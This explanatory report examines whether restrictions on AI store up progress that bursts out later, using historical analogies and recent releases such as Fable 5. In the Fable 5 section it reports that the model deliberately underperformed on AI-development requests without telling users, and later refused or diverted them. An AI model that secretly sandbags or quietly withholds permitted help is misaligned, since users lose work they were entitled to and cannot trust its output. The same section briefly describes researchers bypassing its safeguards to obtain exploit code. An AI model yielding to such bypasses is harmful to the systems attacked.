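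In laser terms, AI research was still below its threshold, so a burst after a restriction would have faded. The estimate is rough, though, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return on each point is rising. The share of OpenAI's research computing used by its own coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. AI research could cross the threshold during a restriction, in which case the burst afterwards might not fade.

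### How quickly rivals catch up

A finished model keeps its capability but loses its advantage once another developer releases one as good. Among American developers this can happen within weeks. In Epoch AI's scores on the index, OpenAI's GPT-5 led from August 2025 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook it 103 days later. OpenAI regained the lead 23 days after that with GPT-5.2, and Anthropic passed that model 56 days later. In February 2026, Google overtook the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic two weeks after they came out. The scores are uncertain by several points, so some of these leads may not have been real.

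Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points on the index. OpenAI took more than eight months to gain 8 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so the four-month figure may understate the gap.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily. On cybersecurity, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 6 to 7. Newman puts the Chinese lag at about 8 months in real use.

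### The most that one developer can store

These lags limit how much capability a restriction on a single developer can store. Suppose a government stops one company from releasing models, but the company goes on improving them in private at v points a month. Its nearest rival is L months behind and improves at the same speed. For the first L months, the company's last release is still the best public model, and its hidden lead grows by v points each month. After that, the rival's new models improve as fast as the hidden one, so the lead stays at

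maximum lead = v × L

no matter how long the restriction lasts.

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, progress was about one point a month. With a three-month lag, the public would therefore see a jump of at most about 3 points when the restriction was lifted, roughly the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released three months apart. The jump would be the same whether the restriction lasted three months or three years. If the company held back one finished model without improving it, the lead would shrink from the start and disappear after three months.

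The formula has the same form as the one for the laser's maximum store, which is the pump rate times the upper-state lifetime, with the rival's lag in place of the lifetime. The hidden lead reaches its maximum after exactly one lag, whereas a laser reaches only 63% of its maximum after one lifetime. A held-back model also keeps its capability, unlike an excited atom, which loses its energy. The company loses only its advantage, because the public can get the same capability from someone else.

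If the restriction instead stopped the company from training, the company would be nine months behind its rival after a year. If it then recovered all the lost progress, its own models would gain 12 points, but the best publicly available model would still improve by only 3.

| Who has to hold back | Nearest unrestricted rival | Rival's lag | Ceiling, at one point a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American developer | Another American developer | 2 weeks to 3.5 months | 0.5 to 3.5 points |
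| All American developers | Chinese developers | 4 to 12 months | 4 to 12 points |
| Every developer | None | No limit | None |

For China, the low end is Epoch's figure for how far behind open-weight models are, since the best of them are mostly Chinese. The high end is the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would take to catch up.

The ceiling would be higher if the restriction made rivals slower. According to Newman, Chinese developers rely heavily on American models, partly by training on their output, which they can't do with a model they can't access. They also have far fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. The company could also increase its lead by using its hidden model to speed up its own research. The ceiling is therefore more reliable for a restriction of a few months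 than for one of several years.

Falling costs also reduce the value of a held-back model. Newman writes that the cost of a given level of capability drops tenfold a year, which means it halves about every three and a half months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. At tenfold a year, a model held back for a year would cost ten times as much to run as new models with the same score, unless its developer had made it cheaper. If it had become cheaper, many more people could afford it than when the restriction began. The delay could then make the jump in use larger even as the jump in capability got smaller.

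A restriction that binds every developer has no such ceiling, because no rival releases anything better. If all developers kept improving their models for a year without releasing them, the public would eventually see a jump of about 12 points, four times the ceiling for one company with a three-month lag. After two years, the jump would be about 24 points if progress continued at the same pace. But if one capable developer began releasing its models despite the restriction, there would again be a ceiling, determined by that developer's lag.

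## The historical record: other technologies after a pause or ban

No one has yet restricted AI for years and then lifted the restrictions, but wars, laws and treaties have interrupted other technologies. If progress usually builds up during a restriction and comes out in a burst afterward, the histories of some of these technologies should include such bursts.

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical parallels to a compute overhang that builds up during a worldwide five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities, which then ends completely. Many other technologies depend heavily on one input, as vehicles depend on engines and large structures on steel. Heninger asked whether any of them had stopped advancing while its input kept improving, and then caught up quickly. The article opens with his answer, "No".

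### Several hundred graphs

He used two collections of data. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. AI Impacts' own investigation of discontinuous progress has 21 case studies, most of which track record performance. Together they gave him several hundred graphs. He looked for a clear upward trend, then a halt, then rapid growth back to the trend, and researched the history wherever he found this pattern. He counted a case only if something outside the technology had caused the halt and better inputs had driven the recovery, because a halt that happens because engineers are stuck is a poor guide to what a ban would do. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

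The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily in the 1920s and 1930s and stopped in 1939, when the Second World War drew industry into other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and large gains resumed only in 1963. Over the next two years the record rose sharply, nearly reached the old trend line, and then stalled again. The stored input was the jet engine, which engineers had developed for military aircraft during the war. Private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963.

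This is a real case of storage and release, but a slow one. The burst came 18 years after the war ended and about five years after jet engines went on the market. Heninger points out that few people cared about the record, and even the most expensive cars built to break it cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. He thinks that if more had been at stake, somebody would have built a jet car sooner and growth would have been smoother. That is plausible for an interruption that nobody enforced. But under a legal limit on AI, developers couldn't smooth out the growth without breaking the law, and high stakes would make them move faster once the limit ended.

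Optical fibre's graph looks even more like the predicted one, with a trend, a pause and a full recovery, but the pause had a technical cause. Each generation of fibre improved quickly and then levelled off, and most new generations needed one important change. The fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late and brought a bigger improvement. Particle accelerators went through similar waves, as physicists reached the limits of one design and then invented another. Heninger excludes both technologies because nobody was holding back a solution that already existed.

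Prohibition looks like a more promising case. The United States banned alcoholic drinks in 1920 and legalised them again in 1933. In between, American manufacturing improved a great deal and other countries went on making alcohol, so American producers should have had cheaper methods available when the ban ended. Heninger couldn't find comparable costs from before and after, because officials had changed how they recorded prices. He did find estimates that consumption was lower after Prohibition than before it, which he takes as a sign that costs did not drop suddenly. This is weak evidence, because the ban ended during the Great Depression, when people had less to spend on drink.

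Heninger's last example, nuclear power, is about what people expect to happen if restrictions are relaxed. American nuclear plants were getting cheaper to build in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules drove the cost up. People who want to relax those rules hope the cost will fall tenfold, to its 1960s level. A full return to the old trend would make plants about a million times cheaper than they are now, which nobody predicts. But Heninger fitted the trend to only four years, 1963 to 1966, and he accepts that it would probably not have lasted. The absurd millionfold figure comes mostly from extending that trend over half a century, so it is weak evidence about catching up after a pause.

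### Why bursts might be rare

Heninger's first explanation is that governments seldom remove a restriction completely. Passing a rule is easier than repealing one. The coalition that won a temporary ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the restricted industry has lost money and influence. Officials may also write permanent rules during the ban. In 1974 the National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the next year and replaced the halt with strict guidelines. Some of the guidelines have since been loosened, but the field is still more tightly regulated than it was before 1974.

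He also cites research by Zach Freitas-Groff on policies that American voters narrowly approved or rejected in state referendums. The chance that such a policy is still in force falls to about 40% over a few decades and stays there even after a century. This supports Heninger less than it first appears to, because about 60% of the policies do not survive, which makes repeal common enough over a few decades for stored progress to matter. The figures also don't show how suddenly the repeals took effect.

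For AI, the argument from persistence applies best to laws. A company that delays one training run by six weeks doesn't have to defeat a hostile coalition to resume it. If a law does outlast its planned end, whatever accumulates under it has more time to do so.

A ban can also drive away investors and skilled workers. Investors fund young technologies because they expect large profits later, and even a short ban makes those profits look doubtful. Heninger expects venture capital to leave quickly and perhaps return quickly. Skilled workers would respond more slowly, but if the ban lasted for years, students would choose other fields and experienced people would change careers. They could take much longer to win back than investors.

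Finally, an input to the restricted technology may stop improving during a pause. Racing cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so engine makers kept improving their engines regardless of what happened to the land speed record. AI companies, by contrast, are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, and some chips are useful only for AI. A limit on training alone would reduce demand for chips less, since developers would still need them to serve customers.

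Heninger concludes that if the ban ended at all, AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one. He still considers a burst plausible and worth worrying about, but not the default outcome.

### What the missing cases prove

Several hundred graphs sound like a large sample, but most of them show technologies that nobody ever stopped from outside. Only the ones that somebody did stop can tell us how often a burst follows, and Heninger doesn't count them. Suppose a burst follows such a pause with probability p. The chance of finding no bursts among n pauses is then

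(1 − p)^n

If half of all outside pauses led to bursts, the chance of finding no bursts would be one in eight in a sample of three pauses, and about one in a thousand in a sample of ten. The study doesn't report how many outside pauses it covered, so its result could be strong evidence or hardly any.

Heninger's method makes it hard to estimate how often a pause is followed by a burst. He first looked for graphs with a rapid recovery and only then investigated their causes. This is a good way to find bursts, but it gave him no reason to look up the history of a technology that was stopped by a war or a law and then grew at an ordinary rate. Such cases would count most heavily against an overhang. He reports that many graphs contain pauses followed by similar or slower growth, which is suggestive, but he doesn't sort these pauses by cause.

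Short bursts could also go unnoticed. In the flow model, most of the excess speed after a one-year pause is gone within six months, so a graph with one point a year would show little more than a dip and a recovery. The effects of longer pauses would be easier to see.

One reader objected that the best examples come from AI itself, because researchers have often beaten records soon after new hardware let them run methods that had needed too much computing power. That is evidence that better hardware can bring quick gains, but it doesn't show what would happen after a ban, since nothing had stopped those researchers from fully using the earlier hardware.

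### Warships after the naval treaties

Another reader suggested a case that Heninger had not considered. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, the main naval powers agreed to limit their fleets, and they largely stopped building new battleships. The treaty limits lapsed in 1936. The United States entered the Second World War with seven full-sized aircraft carriers and one small escort carrier. During the war, it built 10 battleships and 141 more carriers. If an escort carrier counts as 30% of a full-sized one, wartime carrier construction equaled about eight times the original carrier fleet.

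The reader argued that there was an overhang because aircraft had kept improving while the navies built few ships. Designers replaced biplanes with faster monoplanes, engines became more powerful, and pilots learned to land on ships and to attack with torpedoes and by dive-bombing. When the United States began building at full speed, it could produce a much more effective kind of fleet than the one the treaty had restricted.

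Heninger found figures for the total tonnage of many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show a burst for the American navy and possibly the Italian one, but not for any other great power. The American total rose from about 2 million tons in 1940 to 11 million in 1945. A naval historian he consulted then persuaded him not to trust the data. The figures mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and some seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten. He could find no series for the period that was accurate to within a factor of two.

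His other objection, which would hold even with perfect data, is that the size of a navy depends mainly on how much a country wants to spend on it, and countries spend far more during a war. The historian made the same point about carriers: without the war, the United States would not have had more than 30 large ones in 1945, whether or not there had been a treaty. The dates support them, since the limits lapsed in 1936 but the reader had to place the release five years later, at the attack on Pearl Harbor. In laser terms, the war increased the pump power. Aircraft did improve, but that can't explain why the shipyards were so busy.

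The treaty also only partly constrained the countries that signed it. The United States got better performance out of ships that stayed within the weight limits, Britain exploited a loophole, Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan eventually withdrew. Navies used improvements that fitted within the limits straight away, so those improvements added nothing to a later burst. The same would happen under a cap on AI training with methods that work in small runs.

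### Television after the licence freeze

A better-documented burst came from a restriction on spreading a technology that already worked. On 30 September 1948 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, stopped processing applications for new television stations. A text printed in the trade newsletter Television Digest (1951) traces the order to a conference with the industry two weeks earlier on whether to revise the engineering standards and what to do with pending applications in the meantime. Officials expected the freeze to last a few months, but according to Time's *TV Thaw*, it lasted three and a half years while they and the industry struggled with colour television, wartime shortages and a lack of channels.

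Both would-be broadcasters and viewers accumulated during the freeze. TV Technology's *Fifty Years Of UHF TV* puts the number of proposed stations caught by the freeze at 420, and the FCC's *19th annual report* (1954) records more than 700 applications on file when processing resumed. Meanwhile, existing stations stayed on the air, and stations that already had licences kept opening, the last of them in Nashville in September 1950. By 1952, Americans owned over 17 million television sets, although half the country still had no service.

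So this restriction did not drive investors away, although Heninger would expect a ban to do so. The stations already broadcasting kept the public interested and gave applicants a reason to wait.

The FCC issued permits quickly once the freeze ended. It published its *Sixth Report and Order* (1952) on 14 April, resumed processing applications on 1 July, and granted the first 18 permits on 11 July. Trade forecasters had expected 25 to 50 permits by the end of the year, but the FCC granted 175, according to Television Digest's (1953) review of its own predictions. Only 17 of the new stations were on the air by then.

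When processing resumed, 108 commercial stations were on the air. Later counts come from that newsletter, the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting (1953), the FCC's report, the *Yearbook of radio and television* (1955) and the next year's figures from the FCC (1955). The monthly averages are calculated from these counts.

| Period | Commercial stations on the air at the end | Average net gain per month |
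|---|---|---|
| July to December 1952 | 125 | 3 |
| January to June 1953 | 198 | 12 |
| July to October 1953 | 315 | 29 |
| November 1953 to June 1954 | 402 | 11 |
| July 1954 to June 1955 | 458 | 5 |

(The count of 402 may include a few stations that had permission to begin but had not yet done so.)

Station openings closely resembled the output of a Q-switched laser, starting slowly, rising steeply to a peak more than a year after the freeze ended, and then falling. But light builds up in a laser because light produces more light, whereas these stations opened in a wave because the FCC had granted a wave of permits some months before. In June 1953, 285 commercial permit holders were still not on the air, and most of the new stations that had opened were using low-powered equipment while they waited for the rest of their equipment. A queue of projects going through slow construction can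 produce a delayed peak without any feedback.

How quickly a station opened depended on how ready the applicant was. Broadcast Pioneers of Colorado's *the tv freeze* describes a Denver station that signed on only a week after receiving its licence, though *Media Competition and News Diets* (Angelucci, Cagé and Sinkinson, 2023) dates Denver's first commercial broadcast to October, three months later. *Media Competition and News Diets*, which uses the freeze to study television's effect on newspapers, lists the first broadcasts in 19 markets on each side of it. The last 19 markets from before the freeze opened over almost 15 months, and the first 19 afterwards opened over a little more than five. The new pace was nearly three times as fast, but the earlier group were the last stragglers from the old licences, so the normal pace before the freeze was probably higher than theirs.

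The FCC could process applications only so fast, which limited the burst at first. It moved lawyers, engineers and accountants from other work to television and had caught up with the uncontested applications by March 1953. But when several companies wanted the same channel, it had to hold hearings to choose between them, and about 600 applications, most of them competing, were still pending in mid-1953. By 1955, a change in the law had also let anyone with an interest in a case protest against a grant, which delayed new stations further. Each applicant therefore remained restricted after the freeze ended, until the FCC acted on its application.

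The store also ran down. The number of commercial stations with permits rose by 375 in the first year, 90 in the second and 9 in the third, after subtracting those that gave theirs up. By then about 90% of Americans lived within range of a station, so few large areas remained unserved. Growth continued slowly, and Time later reported 496 stations on the air.

Some of the burst came from newly added channels rather than from storage. When the FCC lifted the freeze, it also added 70 ultra-high-frequency (UHF) channels to the 12 existing very-high-frequency (VHF) ones, and nearly two thirds of the first year's permits were for UHF. Most of the 17 million sets people already owned could not receive UHF without a converter. By mid-1954, 78% of the authorised VHF stations were operating but only 59% of the UHF ones, and a year later the FCC called the UHF situation critical. The stored audience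 therefore helped the new VHF stations but held back the UHF ones. If an AI restriction lasted long enough for businesses to build their systems around the permitted models, a very different model released afterwards might spread slowly for the same reason.

The United States had an earlier freeze on building radio stations, during the Second World War. When it ended in 1945 there were 1,056 AM stations, and Television Digest (1953) reports that the total rose every year after that. By mid-1953 the FCC had authorised 2,584, an average growth of about 12% a year. Demand for radio stations evidently survived the freeze, but we can't tell whether there was a burst without the yearly figures and the pre-war trend.

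### Nuclear tests after the moratorium

The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 under a voluntary moratorium with no inspections. It ended abruptly on 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a series of more than 40 tests in two months. By comparison, the United States had averaged 19 tests a year in the 1950s. President John F. Kennedy said in a televised address, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (The White House, 1962), that the Soviet Union had been preparing secretly for many months. Fourteen of the Soviet explosions had a force of a megaton (a million tons of TNT) or more, almost half of the 30 tests of that size the country had ever carried out.

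The Soviet Union had stored a set of weapons and experiments that were ready to test, while the United States had stored much less. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks after the Soviet series began, but it needed far more preparation to test in the atmosphere. Kennedy ordered those preparations in November 1961 and expected the first explosions in late April 1962, almost six months later. Both countries had stopped testing for about the same time, so the length of the pause can't explain the difference, which arose because only the Soviet Union had prepared for the pause to end.

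Kennedy's explanation is the best description in any of these cases of how stored capability is lost. He said that his government had looked into keeping its laboratories permanently ready to test and had found it impossible. Leading scientists would not go on working towards an experiment that might never happen, and large laboratories could not stay on alert while they waited for another country to break an agreement. In some areas, scientists had also analysed the results of the 1958 tests so thoroughly that they could learn no more without new data.

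Skill and readiness fade during a pause, as excited atoms lose their energy, so a late burst of preparation can be worth more than years of waiting. Research without experiments also yields less and less. Both effects closely resemble limits on how much energy a laser can store. AI developers would probably do better on both counts under a limit on large training runs, because they could still do plenty of small experiments and would still have a business to run. A ban that covered experiments as well would put them closer to the position of the American weapons laboratories.

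A burst of tests need not produce a burst of capability. Kennedy judged that the series had brought the Soviet Union substantial gains, especially in powerful warheads light enough for its missiles, but not nuclear superiority. He expected Soviet laboratories to spend the next two or three years analysing the data before another round of tests. His modest overall judgement is easier to believe because he was defending his decision to resume testing and so had reason to stress the Soviet gains.

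Countries also hurried to test before restrictions began. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the United States finished its largest test series up to that time just before the moratorium. The country tested heavily again in the months before the treaty of August 1963, which banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. These surges came from the expectation of a limit, not from stored progress. AI developers who saw a pause coming would have the same reason to start their biggest training runs early. Any measurement of the pause's effect would then have to allow for the progress they had pulled forward, which could make the slowdown look sharper than it was.

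American testing stayed above its old level after the burst. It averaged 43 tests a year in the 1960s, more than twice the rate of the 1950s, even though the moratorium covered the first 20 months of the decade. A store built up in under three years can't account for the higher rate. The arms race had intensified, and the 1963 treaty still allowed underground tests.

In January 1963, when Kennedy postponed underground tests during treaty talks, he promised to stay ready to resume at any time and ruled out another indefinite moratorium, because he did not want to be caught unprepared again (Kennedy (1963), in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). Thirty years later, the United States accepted something close to an indefinite moratorium when Congress imposed a temporary halt and President Bill Clinton extended it in 1993. The last American test listed in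 the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests* (2015) took place in September 1992.

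## Observed cases: AI held back and then released

The AI cases with a usable record involve access to something that already existed, usually a finished model. They are therefore fairly good evidence about what the public gets when a restriction ends, but much weaker evidence about whether research then speeds up.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software, so that they could strengthen their defences first. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* describes one test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write code that exploited an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

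On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. The same day, Glasswing partners could move from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but lacks the cybersecurity safeguards. In the launch announcement, Anthropic told them to expect a model comparable to the preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, said the company released Fable 5 when it did because it had become more confident in its safeguards.

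Those safeguards are mainly classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request. If a request concerns cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (training another model on Fable's answers), the classifiers pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate would vary widely between users, since at launch the classifiers diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. A biologist would get few answers from Fable 5 itself, though a programmer might never notice the classifiers.

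Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). That was twice the price of Opus 4.8 but less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

The launch ran into trouble within days, for two unrelated reasons. The first was a further limit that Anthropic had built in. Fable 5 deliberately gave worse help with requests about developing advanced AI and didn't tell the user. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes researchers' angry reaction and Anthropic's quick retreat. Such requests are now refused or sent to a weaker model, and the user is told.

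The second problem was that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all of them. It objected to the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), arguing that other public models could do the same things and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

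| Dates in 2026 | Fable 5 | Models with fewer safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Early April to 8 June | Not released | Mythos Preview, for Glasswing partners |
| 9 to 12 June | Available to everyone | Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 30 June | Suspended | Mythos 5 suspended, then approved on 26 June for some US organisations |
| From 1 July | Available to everyone again | Mythos 5, with access widening gradually |

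The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. The interruption lasted 19 days, though Bove's (2026) *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* gives it as two weeks and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* as three. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but also stopped harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

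*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI that summer to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### A step in what the public could use

The best publicly available model did improve suddenly on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, four points ahead of Opus 4.8. That result already allows for the safeguards, because Fable 5 took the tests with its fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on. (The ceilings on stored capability given earlier are in points on Epoch AI's index, so the numbers aren't comparable.)

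A four-point lead is modest for a model class that Anthropic had recently thought too dangerous to release. The public version also largely lacked the model's strongest ability, offensive cybersecurity, which had led Anthropic to hold the model back. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cybersecurity tasks, though nobody in those tests was trying to get around the classifiers.

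Very little capability seems to have built up during the two months. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in April, the public would have had roughly the same abilities then, at more than twice the price. The price changed most. At the tenfold yearly fall in costs that Steve Newman describes, it would have dropped by about a third in two months, but Anthropic cut it by more than half. Some of that cut may be a commercial choice, because a company has little reason to set a low price for a model it is rationing.

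The June suspension is a second case of the same switch. The public lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days and then got back the same model with a stricter classifier. The model had accumulated no capability in the meantime. As in cavity dumping, the output was complete before release, without the delay or self-multiplying growth of a Q-switched pulse.

### Did later models arrive faster?

Anthropic's models have been improving faster than they used to, but the change began too early for Fable 5's release to explain it. The evaluator METR studied the company's scores on an index of benchmarks called AECI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress has been about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, half a year before Anthropic held anything back. METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused much of the speedup,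 but it has no decisive evidence.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a sudden jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. On that reading, Anthropic's own use of Mythos probably helped to speed up its research. The June release didn't contribute to this speedup, because Anthropic's staff could already use the model before its public release.

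nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread with a more recent comment on METR's finding, doubts that anything new happened at all. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's progress doubled only in late 2025. Each company had one speed-up of about the same size, so Anthropic's may simply be the gain from reinforcement learning on reasoning, arriving a year later. This seems at least as plausible as METR's explanation, and it has the advantage of explaining OpenAI's speed-up too, which came before AI agents were much use to researchers.

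A public release could speed up the whole field by giving every other developer a better research assistant. Fable 5 was a poor test of this because its classifiers diverted attempts at distillation and, after the early dispute, requests about building advanced AI. Those are the main ways a rival could have used access to make faster progress.

There is also some evidence against a general burst in the months that followed. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of the length of task AI can complete with what OpenAI and Google measured in their own research work. At an 80% success rate, estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times too long for OpenAI's models and 41 times too long for Google's. From June to October, the task length measured in real work at OpenAI also grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. But Naam had no comparable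 data from Anthropic, and Anthropic made METR remove the most important evidence from its published report. Benchmarks are also getting worse at detecting differences in capability. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, so a small change of pace after 9 June could easily have gone unnoticed.

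### Revenue and serving capacity

If the release caused a burst of use, Anthropic's revenue should show some sign of it, but at first sight growth seems to have slowed instead. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the second- and third-quarter figures below from the company's filing, and *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) gives those for the first quarter.

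| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Days with Fable 5 on general sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.8 billion | | none |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | about 144% | 3 to 4 |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | about 47% | 92 |

Anthropic's revenue grew fastest while the company was holding back its best model, and growth slowed in the first quarter when everyone could buy it. The amount of new revenue also fell, from $6.8 billion to about $5.4 billion.

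Quarterly growth partly reflects increases during the previous quarter, though. If revenue grew by the same percentage every month in the first half of the year, it would have been about $5.0 billion in June. Three more months at that level would bring in $15.1 billion, 30% more than in the second quarter. So most of the 47% may reflect customers who arrived before Fable 5 went back on sale. On the same assumption, average monthly revenue in the third quarter was only about 12% above June's. This fits Blodget's conclusion that the company barely grew between July and September.

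The release may still have increased use even though revenue growth slowed, because revenue also depends on prices. Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its third-quarter revenue, but adding that back would raise growth only to about 51%, so it explains little of the slowdown. Most of the company's revenue comes from the tokens customers consume, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A customer who moved the same work from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 would pay twice as much per token, so revenue could rise with no increase in use. Heavy use by subscribers during Fable 5's free introductory period would not add to revenue.

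We also don't know what revenue would have been without the release. The boom began before Mythos. Thompson dates it to Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which made AI agents popular, and agents use very large numbers of tokens. If that boom was fading by the summer, growth could have slowed even if Fable 5 added a good deal of revenue.

Serving capacity did limit use, at least for some customers. Anthropic made Fable 5 fully available to those who paid by the token, but planned to include it in subscriptions only until 22 June and to restore it once the company had enough computing power. When the model came back in July, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it for a week, then had to buy credits. Anthropic also appears to have had no spare chips, since it was buying short-term computing power that cost significantly more than its long-term supply. It mainly blamed this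 expense for its third-quarter operating loss.

So even a finished model can't reach everyone at full strength on release day, because its developer has to run it on chips that are already busy, much as the FCC had to work through its queue of television licence applications. But the public figures don't show how much demand Anthropic turned away, or whether the shortage lasted all summer.

### GPT-2, Italy and Nvidia's H20

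In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to mass-produce misleading text. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions. The average scores were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, as OpenAI reported in *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019).

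After nine months of waiting, the final step in GPT-2's release added about 0.2 points, less than a third of what the step before it had added. A staged release can spread out a jump in this way, although larger versions would probably have brought diminishing gains on this test however OpenAI released them. By August, two graduate students had also published their own copy of the full-sized model, which removed much of the restriction's effect. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November. Because GPT-2 is so weak by current standards, we can learn about the method of release from this case but hardly anything about the danger.

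Italy's case is closer to a controlled experiment, because Italy lost access to ChatGPT while its neighbours kept it. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in Italy and other European countries, before and after the ban. They found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways round the block also rose, as did the use of Tor, software that hides a user's location.

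If that is right, output was back to normal weeks before the ban ended and, as in a laser with a leaking Q-switch, there was no stored capability to release in a burst in May. However, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later study of over 36,000 GitHub users by the same economists, found that the ban briefly increased the quantity and quality of less experienced programmers' output and made experienced ones less productive on routine tasks. The earlier finding that output fell by half was a surprisingly large effect for a four-month-old chatbot, so the later result deserves more weight. Neither study was designed to measure what happened when access returned.

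Sales barely recovered when the US relaxed its controls on one AI chip. In April 2025, the US government began to require a licence for sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. The government reversed course that summer and began to grant licences. Yet Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the restriction began. Nvidia had chips and permission to sell them, but Chinese authorities had meanwhile discouraged companies from buying them. These sales figures don't measure how a substantial inflow of chips would have changed Chinese AI.

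### A burst with no restriction behind it

The sharpest acceleration in the recent record did not follow a change in the rules. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss (log-perplexity) of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on text from the company's own code. Lower loss means better prediction. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after the trend broke in February, which is 7.1 times as fast.

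No government or company is known to have lifted a limit on OpenAI's training that February. If one had, many people would now cite this graph as proof that restrictions store up progress. So anyone who attributes a burst to the end of a restriction has to show that the burst would not have happened anyway.

OpenAI's return to larger pretraining runs may have released stored progress. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's account, OpenAI solved its technical problems, applied the methods it had accumulated, and then used its spare computing power in a series of larger runs. If so, an engineering failure had held back both a compute overhang and an algorithmic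 overhang.

The numbers make this plausible but don't settle it. Two years of stored progress plus six months of ordinary progress would account for two and a half of the three and a half years' worth. The old rate is probably also too low a standard, because it includes the years when pretraining was stuck. Later results will be more informative, because loss should soon go back to falling more slowly if OpenAI was releasing stored progress, but could keep falling fast if AI is now speeding up the research.

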